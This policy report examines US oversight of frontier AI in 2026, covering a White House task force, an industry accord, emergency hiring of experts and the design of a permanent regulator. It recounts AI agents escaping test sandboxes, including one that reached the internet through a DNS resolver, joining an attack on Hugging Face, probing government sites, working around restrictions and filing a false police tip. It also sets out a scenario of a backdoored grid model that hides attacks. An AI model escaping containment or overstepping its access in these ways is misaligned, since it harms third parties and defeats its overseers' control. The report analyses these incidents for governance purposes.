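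The centre has lasted longer than any of the temporary teams in this comparison, and its methods and agreements with companies have survived two name changes. But in its three years, officials have changed its mission and moved its senior staff closer to the White House without needing a vote in Congress. By contrast, Carter had to submit his plan to Congress when he reorganised the NRC after Three Mile Island. A statute could give the centre's director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its findings, but it would not guarantee money or staff, just as it did not for the White House pandemic office.

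## The White House Super Intelligence Force, 2026

The Super Intelligence Force is a temporary group of senior American officials with 120 days to recommend how the federal government should handle AI. President Trump announced it on 4 October 2026. In the preceding months AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had repeatedly escaped from their developers' tests and interfered with other organisations' computers. Three of the group's four leaders run federal agencies, so they have far more power than the members of most temporary teams, but none of them is an AI researcher.

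### Two escapes at OpenAI

In July thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a test environment that should have had no connection to the internet. Hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). It shut the agents down, stopped training for two weeks and announced stricter security on 18 August. It later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and admitted that agents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

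The stricter security failed on 20 September, during an OpenAI test of how well an agent could find information. OpenAI had tried to block the agent's internet access, but the agent found it could still reach a DNS resolver, a service that converts website names into the numerical addresses computers use. It sent questions to a public chatbot through the resolver. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration error.

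OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped running its most capable models and published a technical report on 25 September, five days after the escape. It is unclear whether the government learned of the escape before the report came out. The delay probably did little harm, because the model had only consulted a chatbot, but agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do a lot of damage in that time.

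Other incidents took much longer to come out. Also on 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing what its agents had done on federal websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two cases. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys, which work like passwords for programs that request data, but collected only public information. Agents also took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere online without being told to.

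OpenAI warned the agencies involved. The SEC replied that the agents had seen nothing confidential, and the Department of Education found no sign that they had affected its website or databases. Transluce, an independent research firm, said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, and it found signs of an attempt on a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI has not confirmed either attempt. If Transluce is right, outsiders can sometimes catch incidents that a developer has missed or has not disclosed.

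Trump had agreed that week with Xi Jinping, China's president, to share information about AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the date as 1 October, after an 11-day pause. No federal agency had the power to require a longer one. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the NRC kept the plant's undamaged reactor shut until 1985.

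The company made substantial changes. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and in November it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It had delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because of its researchers' concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The next day, however, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. The company's willingness to act after an incident had become public is weak evidence of how it would treat a warning known only internally.

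### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Its staff monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They look for dangers involving hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure that the model does not break into other systems.
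2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Large banks organise their risk controls in much the same way, but government supervisors can also inspect a bank and punish it for ignoring a warning. The accord creates no legal duties, and its four layers do not include telling the government about an incident. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

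Participants disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Outside audits would be a real improvement if the auditors could see everything they needed and publish their main findings. But no regulator backs the accord as the NRC backed the nuclear industry's self-inspection.

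### Anthropic's report tests the task force

Five days after Trump announced the task force, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had already reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems.

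In one of the new cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm, but the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". They could hardly have worked out on their own that the tip came from an AI model in a company's test, so they depended on Anthropic to tell them.

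The task force's first case, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, involved a test model that submitted visa applications. Within a week of Anthropic's report, the task force's leaders told AI companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrections would "not be tolerated".

The leaders warned companies quickly, but they did not announce a penalty for reporting such an incident late, and no federal rule set a deadline. Nuclear plants must notify local authorities within 15 minutes, while AI companies still have to guess what counts as late. The warning also risked discouraging disclosure, because it followed a report that Anthropic had published about its own models. A fixed deadline, with milder treatment for companies that meet it, would be fairer and would probably produce more reports.

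### The leaders and their assignments

Trump gave the task force two aims that may conflict. In his announcement, which ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes, it would help America continue to "lead the World" in AI while also protecting Americans' interests. Its members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Four officials lead it:

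- **Jay Clayton**, the chair, is the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. He was a corporate lawyer and then chairman of the SEC during Trump's first term. He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord.
- **Andrew Ferguson** chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition. He was previously Virginia's solicitor general, the state's chief appeals lawyer.
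- **Scott Kupor** directs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. He spent many years at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. His first job for the task force is to consult the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries.
- **Emil Michael**, a vice chair, is the defence undersecretary responsible for research and engineering, and was once a senior executive at Uber. He is setting up a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

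Michael's assignment responds most directly to the events of the summer. A shared reporting system could help companies avoid one another's mistakes, as incident reports have done in the nuclear industry since 1979. But the Pentagon is an awkward choice to run it, because Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the department in June, and any company might hesitate to report its worst incidents to a large customer.

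The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It also commissioned a report on AI's risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of part-time advisers from outside government. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three areas: cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure such as power grids; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes; and "model control and accountability", which should cover agents that escape from tests and the companies responsible for them.

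### The case for a single group

Before October, CAISSI, the NSA, the Treasury and the White House had separate roles in handling frontier AI, sometimes with little coordination. A company that discovered a serious problem might not have known which of them to contact. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that voluntary reviews managed within the Commerce Department had already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

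One group with the president's backing could give companies a single contact and settle disputes between agencies, much as Harold Denton's appointment reduced the confusion at Three Mile Island. Clayton already does a similar job with the intelligence agencies, which guard their independence. Frances Townsend, who was George W. Bush's homeland security adviser, also thinks the task force could strengthen national security (RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win*, 2026).

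The group's members disagree about what it should do. Curi reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that new rules would slow development and reduce competition. A wide membership is useful because an agreement among these people would probably hold, but they may agree only on measures that change little. Kupor has suggested that the group might recommend dividing AI regulation among agencies. This could work if each agency had a clear task and the White House kept a central record of incidents.

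Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, has suggested other priorities, including industry self-regulation, the security of openly published models, and talks with China (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Open models and China matter because all the accord's signatories are American, so a Chinese developer can publish a powerful model without breaking any promise to Trump. Daws adds that Clayton may let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

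### Kupor's argument against fixed rules

Critics accuse the administration of neglecting AI policy. Kupor told Curi that it was right to avoid detailed legislation because AI is changing quickly. He thought the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and write rules that had unintended consequences. He also insisted that officials had to take the public's anxieties seriously.

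A good example of his concern is the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, which required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The threshold is easy to check, but as developers learn to get more from each calculation, a new model below it may be more dangerous than older ones above it. If Congress had put that number in a statute, changing it would require another law. A badly drafted rule could also burden small companies while missing the most dangerous systems.

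The argument is much weaker against simple duties. A law could require a company to tell the government within a day when its model breaks into someone else's computers, and that rule would make sense whatever the model's size or design. Congress can also give an agency a lasting purpose and let it write the technical details. The NRC wrote its emergency rules after Three Mile Island under a basic law from 1954, and it can revise them as reactors change. Amodei, whose company would have to obey an American AI law, had proposed his own principles for legislation publicly by early December.

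Kupor and other officials also think securities law gives the accord more force than it seems to have. If an outside auditor sends the board a written warning and the directors ignore it, investors who lose money may sue them. Directors take that risk seriously, but investors would sue over their own losses, usually after the harm had happened, and the owner of a hacked website might get nothing. Public companies must also disclose more than private ones, and Basu reports that OpenAI has delayed its stock market listing.

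### The five questions

The task force depends heavily on AI companies for information. OpenAI's own systems detected the September escape, and the government seems to have learned about several earlier incidents weeks or months after they happened. Michael's reporting system could shorten those delays, but no rule announced so far requires companies to use it, and even honest companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed. The government would therefore also need independent researchers such as Transluce, and agencies that can recognise an AI agent on their own websites.

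All four leaders trained as lawyers. Michael and Kupor know the technology industry well, and Clayton can draw on mathematicians and hackers at the NSA, but experience investing in technology companies does not teach someone how a model escaped. By contrast, the scientists Steven Chu took to BP's offices could do their own calculations. This task force's job is closer to policy than to engineering, so it does not need four AI researchers at the top, but it does need some to take part when it decides what companies must report and how quickly.

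The task force's clearest gap is the absence of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Trump asked the task force to coordinate with organisations that run critical infrastructure, which is a large part of CISA's normal work, but *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) describes the agency as "nowhere to be seen" in the project. CISA might have struggled to contribute much after its staff cuts. Even so, a utility that already trusts its contacts there may be slow to share problems with a new group run by the intelligence director. The June order did give CISA a role, and it also directed Kupor's personnel office to expand a programme for hiring cybersecurity specialists (White House). The programme would help only if the recruits reached the agencies that needed them.

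The task force cannot create binding law, and according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported, its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Its leaders have more authority in their ordinary jobs. The FTC, for example, can sue companies that deceive consumers, so Ferguson might be able to act against one that publicly promised safety controls it did not have. Such a case would probably take years and would come too late to stop a dangerous model.

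Most of the tools for testing models belong to the NSA and CAISSI, and Michael can take incident definitions from CAISSI's October guidance. The reporting system is the main new tool the task force has promised, and its value will depend on whether someone keeps reading and investigating the reports after the group's work ends.

By early December the task force did not appear to have published any findings or reporting rules. Its 120 days end on 12 February 2027 if they are counted from the adoption of the charter, as Gold does. Its leaders will still have their government jobs then, unless Trump moves them, and could carry out some of its recommendations themselves. They would need Congress to make incident reporting a legal duty that a later president could not simply cancel.

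## Bringing AI experts into government during a crisis

None of the Super Intelligence Force's four leaders is an AI researcher, so in an emergency they would have to borrow people who are. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines how quickly the US government could bring in such experts. It concludes that hiring takes months when a crisis allows only days or weeks. Most of the delay comes from steps the government could complete in advance.

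### What the study covered

The researchers asked AI security specialists to suggest crises that were plausible within two to five years, and chose seven that the federal government would have to handle. In one, hackers steal and publish a model that can help design pathogens. In another, a military warning system raises false alarms and hides its reasoning. In a third, an AI agent escapes from a test. OpenAI's agents did this eight months after the study was published, although OpenAI shut them down itself.

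The researchers then interviewed current and former officials and outside experts, used public information to work out where AI specialists are employed, and compared the government's hiring rules. They considered only US citizens, because the work might involve classified information. They sorted the necessary skills into eight kinds:

| Expertise | What these specialists could do in a crisis |
|---|---|
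| Foundational research and safety engineering | Work out why a model behaves as it does and how to control it |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Test what a model can do and trace bad behaviour to its source |
| Multi-agent safety | Stop several AI agents from colluding or making each other's errors worse |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Track a running model, restore an earlier version or shut it down |
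| Adversarial defence | Find and remove backdoors, and protect a model from further attack |
| Application security | Block jailbreaks and secure the software through which people use a model |
| Data integrity and forensics | Find corrupted training data and establish where it came from |
| System safety and risk governance | Check a developer's controls against recognised standards |

An appendix adds a ninth kind of expertise, security engineering, which includes protecting data centres and stored model weights. A single crisis could require most of these skills, so one brilliant person would not be enough.

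### Where the experts work

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found that most people with the relevant AI skills work outside government. Frontier AI companies employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security, while CAISI had slightly more than 20 staff at the time. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 AI specialists in 2024, but a number of them soon left. Top researchers at AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year, far above federal pay limits.

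Outside experts are probably easiest to bring in quickly from federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND, which already work for the government and employ many people with security clearances. University experts have deep theoretical knowledge but are scattered and less used to emergencies. Nonprofit groups such as METR, which tests frontier models, have very relevant skills but few staff.

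Any count of AI security experts is a best guess, because companies do not like to reveal who works on what, outsiders cannot count the specialists at the NSA, and the government has no complete list of its own experts. Interviewees were most worried about the shortage of people who understand both AI and another field, such as biology or hacking. Such people can translate between specialists, an ability nobody can acquire during a crisis.

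### Three faster ways to hire

An agency normally has to advertise a job and assess the applicants competitively, but three routes let it avoid much of this. It can borrow an employee from certain other organisations under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. It can appoint someone temporarily as an expert or consultant. It can also hire under Schedule A, a set of exceptions that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) authorises for particular kinds of jobs.

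| | Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Expert or consultant | Schedule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres, after 90 days in their jobs | Anyone with the expertise, including company employees | Usually anyone, though one category is only for university faculty |
| Work allowed | Most technical work, but not supervising federal staff | Leading a project, but not doing regular employees' work or covering staff shortages | Broad, and can include regular employees' work |
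| Who pays | The agency and the employer negotiate, and the employer can pay everything | The agency, up to a base rate of about $163,000 a year in 2025, unless the expert waives pay | The agency, on the normal federal scale |
| Time to hire | Usually three to six months, sometimes a year | Possibly short, but internal checks can cause delays | Usually weeks or months |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act costs the government little but excludes for-profit companies, so an agency could use it to borrow a researcher from METR but not from Anthropic.

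The rules for consultants allow agencies to bring in company employees. But an agency that already has staff who test AI models may not be able to bring in more testers as consultants, because they would be doing regular employees' work. Having some in-house expertise could therefore make it harder for an agency to bring in more experts.

Schedule A's "critical hiring need" category avoids both problems. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thinks an agency could conceivably use it within days or a couple of weeks. But the person can work for only 30 days in any 12-month period, or 60 with an extension. OPM can create new Schedule A categories without Congress, but only Congress can make large changes to pay or open the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies. Congress has already allowed the Defense Department to exchange staff with private firms.

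### Security clearances

Experts hired into government need a security clearance before they can see classified information. Before granting one, investigators interview the person's relatives, colleagues and neighbours, among others. A Secret clearance usually takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often closer to a year.

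An agency can grant an interim clearance after an initial review, which may save several months. According to one interviewee, the Defense Department has begun to issue some of these in days or weeks. Other agencies restrict what interim clearance holders can see so severely that the holders can do little useful work. Even a full clearance may take weeks or months to transfer between agencies.

Using illegal drugs in the year before applying often disqualifies a candidate. This includes cannabis, even where state law allows it. Some agencies also count much older drug use against candidates. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggests considering a shorter period for important AI experts and making waivers more consistent.

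The rule that only US citizens can get a security clearance excludes many more people. In 2022, non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates from American universities. Some of them could help with unclassified work, but a plan that covers only citizens leaves out a large part of the field.

### Shares and reluctant employers

Federal criminal law bars government employees from working on a matter that would directly affect their own finances. AI companies pay researchers partly in shares or rights to future shares, and these can create a conflict of interest even before the researcher fully owns them. Few people would sell a large holding to work for the government for two weeks.

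The government can reduce this problem by hiring someone as a special government employee, a status for people who expect to work no more than 130 days in a year. Their usual employer can keep paying them, and some ethics rules are less strict. They are still banned from working on matters that affect their finances, so an agency may have to grant a waiver or keep them away from certain decisions. Restrictions can also continue after they leave government. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns its staff that they may be unable to work on the same matter when they return to the university.

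The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that conflicts of interest are less dangerous in crisis work because the work is short and mostly technical. This seems too optimistic. If a model caused a blackout, a technical finding about the cause could decide whether the developer had to pay for the damage, and the people who knew the model best would probably own shares in the developer.

Employers may also refuse to release staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or nonprofit can end an assignment at any time, even one it agreed to before the crisis. An AI company might need its engineers to check whether its own products had the same flaw. But if its model was involved, the company might be eager to help repair the damage and protect its reputation.

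### A compromised AI system in the power grid

In one of the institute's scenarios, several regional grid operators share an AI system that watches for cyber-attacks. Power flows start to fluctuate without explanation, but the system reports no problems. It has also stopped flagging a type of suspicious probe. The operators suspect that a foreign adversary, which invaded an American ally the week before, hid a backdoor in the model. The system may be helping the attackers, but if the operators turn it off, they lose much of their ability to detect attacks across the grid.

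Suppose the operators ask for federal help on Monday 4 January 2027. The best person to examine the model is an American engineer at a frontier AI company who has no security clearance.

| Step | Present rules, very fast | Present rules, more typical | Prepared reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government identifies her | 8 January | 8 January | 5 January |
| It hires her | 22 January | 8 April | Before the crisis |
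| It clears her | 12 February (interim) | 8 July | Before the crisis |
| She starts work | 12 February | 8 July | 7 January |

These dates depend on several assumptions:

- **Assumptions in every case:** her company did not build the grid's model, it agrees to release her, and no other conflict or past drug use disqualifies her. She needs a Top Secret clearance.
- **Assumptions in the very fast case:** finding her takes four days, hiring her under Schedule A takes two weeks, and an interim clearance takes another three weeks.
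- **Assumptions in the more typical case:** finding her again takes four days. Hiring takes three months and the clearance takes six, both at the low end of the institute's estimates. The government starts both on 8 January.
- **Assumptions for the reserve:** she already has a clearance, a badge, a computer and some training. Finding her takes one day, and checking for conflicts and activating her takes two more.

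Under present rules, she would start after about five and a half weeks if nearly everything went well, but more typically after six months. If her clearance took a year, she would not start until January 2028. On the very fast route, her 60 days would run out in mid-April, and her interim clearance might not let her see intelligence about the attacker.

The reserve would not speed up the clearance process itself. The government might have had to start it about a year earlier to have her ready on 4 January 2027.

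Some of the work could probably start sooner than the calendar shows, however. The grid operators control the system, so they could invite her or the developer's engineers to examine it immediately, much as the utility at Three Mile Island called in engineers from across the industry. She would need the clearance to compare her findings with secret intelligence, or to check whether classified systems had the same backdoor. The government could save a lot of time by deciding in advance which tasks do not need clearances.

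### A reserve corps and retainer contracts

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. A permanent office would recruit experts from companies, universities and nonprofits, get them security clearances and train them with the agencies they might have to help. Members would have employment protections like those of military reservists. The institute suggests exercises perhaps twice a year, possibly alongside major AI conferences that many reservists already attend.

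It compares four places that could house the corps without choosing one. The White House would attract talented people, but a new president could easily abandon the programme. The Department of Homeland Security has emergency powers and experience, but several researchers at frontier companies said they would be less willing to work for it. NIST, which houses CAISI, understands AI but has little money or experience of crises. The Energy Department has the scientists and close ties to research centres. The institute's reservation is that emergency response is not the department's main mission, though this matters less because the department already runs NEST, the nuclear emergency reserve.

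The institute gives no total cost. A first Top Secret clearance costs more than $5,000, so clearing 200 reservists would cost more than $1 million. If each trained for ten days a year at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, about $625 a day, their pay would add about $1.25 million a year. The numbers of reservists and training days are assumptions, and neither sum includes the office's staff, travel or equipment. The corps would probably still cost much less than employing 200 experts permanently.

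Keeping a list of willing people is much less useful than training them. During the Cold War the government set up the National Defense Executive Reserve, a pool of volunteers, mostly from industry, who would work for the government in a national emergency. They were never activated. In a 1983 report, Congress's auditors found that the reserve had too few members, uneven training, very little money and vague job assignments, and the programme lapsed after the Cold War. NEST has done better, probably because its members train regularly and do closely related work every day.

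Retainer contracts would be a simpler alternative. An agency would choose and clear experts in advance but pay only for the hours they worked. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already signs contracts for goods and services before disasters. An agency could also sign a general contract with several companies and let them compete for each task. Setting up such a contract usually takes several months or more, but the agency can then order work within weeks, or one to two months at the slowest.

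Contractors avoid many of the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees, and their companies earn money instead of losing staff. Hiring experts on contract would probably not need a new law. But contractors need the same clearances as employees and are harder to include in joint exercises. The fields with the fewest experts may also have too few companies to compete on price.

### What the government has done since

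By early December 2026 the government did not appear to have created an AI reserve corps. Its largest new recruitment programme is the United States Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 with an initial goal of 1,000 people. It offers early-career technologists two-year jobs in federal agencies. The programme began after many experienced staff had left. Nextgov's *OPM seeks cybersecurity talent to join Tech Force* (2026) reports that the administration had pushed out more than 19,500 technology, data and cybersecurity workers.

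Companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to refer candidates. According to *United States Tech Force*, an online encyclopedia article, recruits can take leave from their employers and keep their shares. This makes the jobs more attractive, but a conflict of interest has much more time to affect their work during a two-year appointment than during a two-week one.

Progress has been slow for a programme meant to simplify hiring. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) gives these figures:

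| Date in 2026 | Tech Force recruits at work |
|---|---|
| May | 10, with about 200 hired |
| June | About 60 |
| November | About 500 |

On 2 June, Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, told agencies that 911 people who had passed technical assessments were available for Tech Force jobs as software engineers, data analysts and project managers. He asked agencies to remove delays in arranging interviews, confirming funding, starting security checks and preparing for new staff. The Energy Department's chief information officer also complained that onboarding took too long. A reserve would need to solve the same problems before an emergency.

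President Trump's order of the same day gave OPM 60 days, until 1 August, to expand Tech Force's hiring and placement of cybersecurity specialists, a role OPM had already created to protect important federal systems. It is unclear how many extra specialists were hired because of the order. Newhouse (2026), in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*, reports that OPM issued wider guidance in August, which set a goal for at least 33% of people hired from outside government to be early in their careers.

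The programme also has branches for particular agencies. OPM started NASA Force in March, and the Pentagon launched its own version at the end of June (Graham 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). In November Kupor said he planned more such branches.

Tech Force could help agencies modernise their computers and defend them against attacks, but it is not the reserve the institute proposed. Its members work full time for a fixed period, and most were not recruited to investigate frontier models. A few with the right skills could still be valuable in a crisis, because they would already have badges, computers and colleagues inside the government.

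### Who would direct the outsiders

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gives four main reasons to prepare a surge of outside experts instead of relying only on permanent staff. Keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at competitive salaries would be extremely expensive. The people with the most current knowledge usually work at the companies building new models. With a surge, the government can also choose different experts as threats change, and bring them in faster than it can fill permanent jobs.

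The argument about current knowledge is strong, because a permanent employee who last worked on a frontier model two years ago may know little about how the newest ones behave. Cost is a less convincing objection to a substantial permanent team, since Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff without matching the salaries of leading companies. The United States would need hundreds of permanent experts only if it tried to keep every skill in-house.

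The main objection to relying on a surge is that outsiders need informed insiders to decide which experts to call, give them a useful question and recognise a bad answer. The institute's own findings support this. Federal hiring teams often lack the technical knowledge to judge AI specialists, and its interviewees thought that temporary recruits would struggle to fill roles such as project manager and team leader.

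Federal guidance on contractors supports the same conclusion. When contractors do especially important or sensitive work, it requires an agency to have "sufficient internal capability" to evaluate their work and develop alternatives. Otherwise, officials would approve whatever the contractor recommended. A second outside expert could check the first, but if the two disagreed, an official would still have to choose between them without understanding either.

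Steven Chu's scientists lost weeks during the Gulf oil spill partly because the government had too few officials who could guide them. In the grid scenario, an AI engineer might find the backdoor quickly but not know which parts of the system were safe to switch off. Officials who already understood both the grid and AI could connect her with the right operators on the first day.

The institute accepts that permanent expertise matters, and wants every agency to begin by listing the AI specialists it already has. It leaves other researchers to work out how to employ more people to prevent AI disasters. The government could therefore adopt the institute's proposals for a reserve without accepting that permanent hiring is too expensive. It would probably need a small permanent team first, to recruit the reservists, run their exercises and judge their work.

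## What a permanent oversight body for frontier AI would need

A reserve of AI experts can help in an emergency, but only a permanent body could also inspect companies at other times and order them to stop using a model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) offers an early list of what the American government would need. It considers three emergencies: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign power steals a powerful model, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. For each one, it examines how officials would find out and what they could do next. Its ten recommendations include inspectors inside AI companies, an emergency unit and regular drills. The government has carried out few of them in full.

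### Information and incident reports

In the first of these scenarios, a company lets its newest model do much of the research, which then goes about ten times faster. Some employees think this endangers national security but do not know whom to tell, or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues therefore wanted a hotline with staff who could recognise an AI emergency, and regular government interviews with employees of frontier companies. Both would be cheap, but they depend on people choosing to talk. An oversight body would also need the right to demand documents and test results, and the law would have to require companies to report incidents by a fixed deadline.

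California has had such a duty since January 2026, under SB 53. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Frontier developers have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to warn the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeated violations in New York. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers should write and publish safety plans. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California carries out its law to affect AI policy around the world.

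Even so, these laws may miss the kind of incident that caused most alarm in 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June. Under the state laws, an incident generally counts only if it causes actual harm, such as an injury or loss of property, or if the model deceives its developer to evade controls. The federal draft did not require harm, but it left out deception. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July are not known to have injured anyone, so California's definition might not have covered the attack. A better definition would include near-misses, deception and any unauthorised entry into computer systems.

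One reason to put inspectors inside AI companies is that companies cannot report what they have not noticed. Wasil and colleagues suggested copying the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for a law requiring independent monitors at every AI company. An inspector could read test results as they arrived and question the engineers directly. This would be particularly useful for models that a company uses internally for months before releasing them, or never releases.

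### Testing staff and computers

A testing requirement from Congress would be effective only if the agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every release, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its critique of an OpenAI policy blueprint.

If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, including salary, benefits, a secure office, equipment and support, CAISSI's $10 million would pay for 25 people and nothing else. A large enough staff, say 200 people, would cost $80 million a year. If ten of them worked at each of five leading developers, 150 would remain to test models, investigate incidents, write rules and run exercises.

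The assumption of $400,000 per person seems reasonable. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000, including the supplement for expensive cities. Pensions, health insurance and other benefits might add a third, which leaves about $135,000 for everything else. Two established safety agencies, the NRC and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), have budgets of slightly less than $400,000 per person. The NTSB investigates transport accidents but does not regulate anyone.

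| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, if it spent everything on specialists | $10 million | 25 | $400,000 |
| An AI oversight body with 200 specialists | $80 million | 200 | $400,000 |
| NTSB | About $140 million | About 430 | About $325,000 |
| NRC | About $940 million | About 2,800 | About $335,000 |

Two hundred AI specialists would cost a little over half as much as the NTSB, the country's accident investigator, and less than a tenth as much as the NRC, its nuclear regulator. The agency figures are approximate ones from recent years and also include contractors, laboratories and travel, so the comparison is only a rough check.

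Federal salaries would still be far below what AI companies pay. If the body paid each specialist $300,000, the full cost per person would rise to about $535,000, and 200 people would cost $107 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited skilled people at much lower salaries, so very high pay may not be essential. But an American agency would have to recruit in the same cities as the companies.

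The June draft would have given CAISSI's predecessor $100 million a year and let it pay more than the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). If the centre had employed 200 people at $400,000 each, it would have had $20 million left for computing. At an assumed $2.50 an hour for each advanced chip, that would rent about 900 chips around the clock, a sixth of the number in Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer. This would be enough to test openly published models and run safety experiments. Testers would still need to use the developer's own computers for the largest unreleased models, so the law should require developers to provide access.

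### Power to delay or stop a model

The European Union has the broadest powers of this kind. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. The rules apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe. Developers do not need the Office's approval before releasing a model.

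American proposals differ most on how dangerous a model must be before the government can block it. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a high threshold. Citing Politico, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could act only if it foresaw an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model evading its developer's controls.

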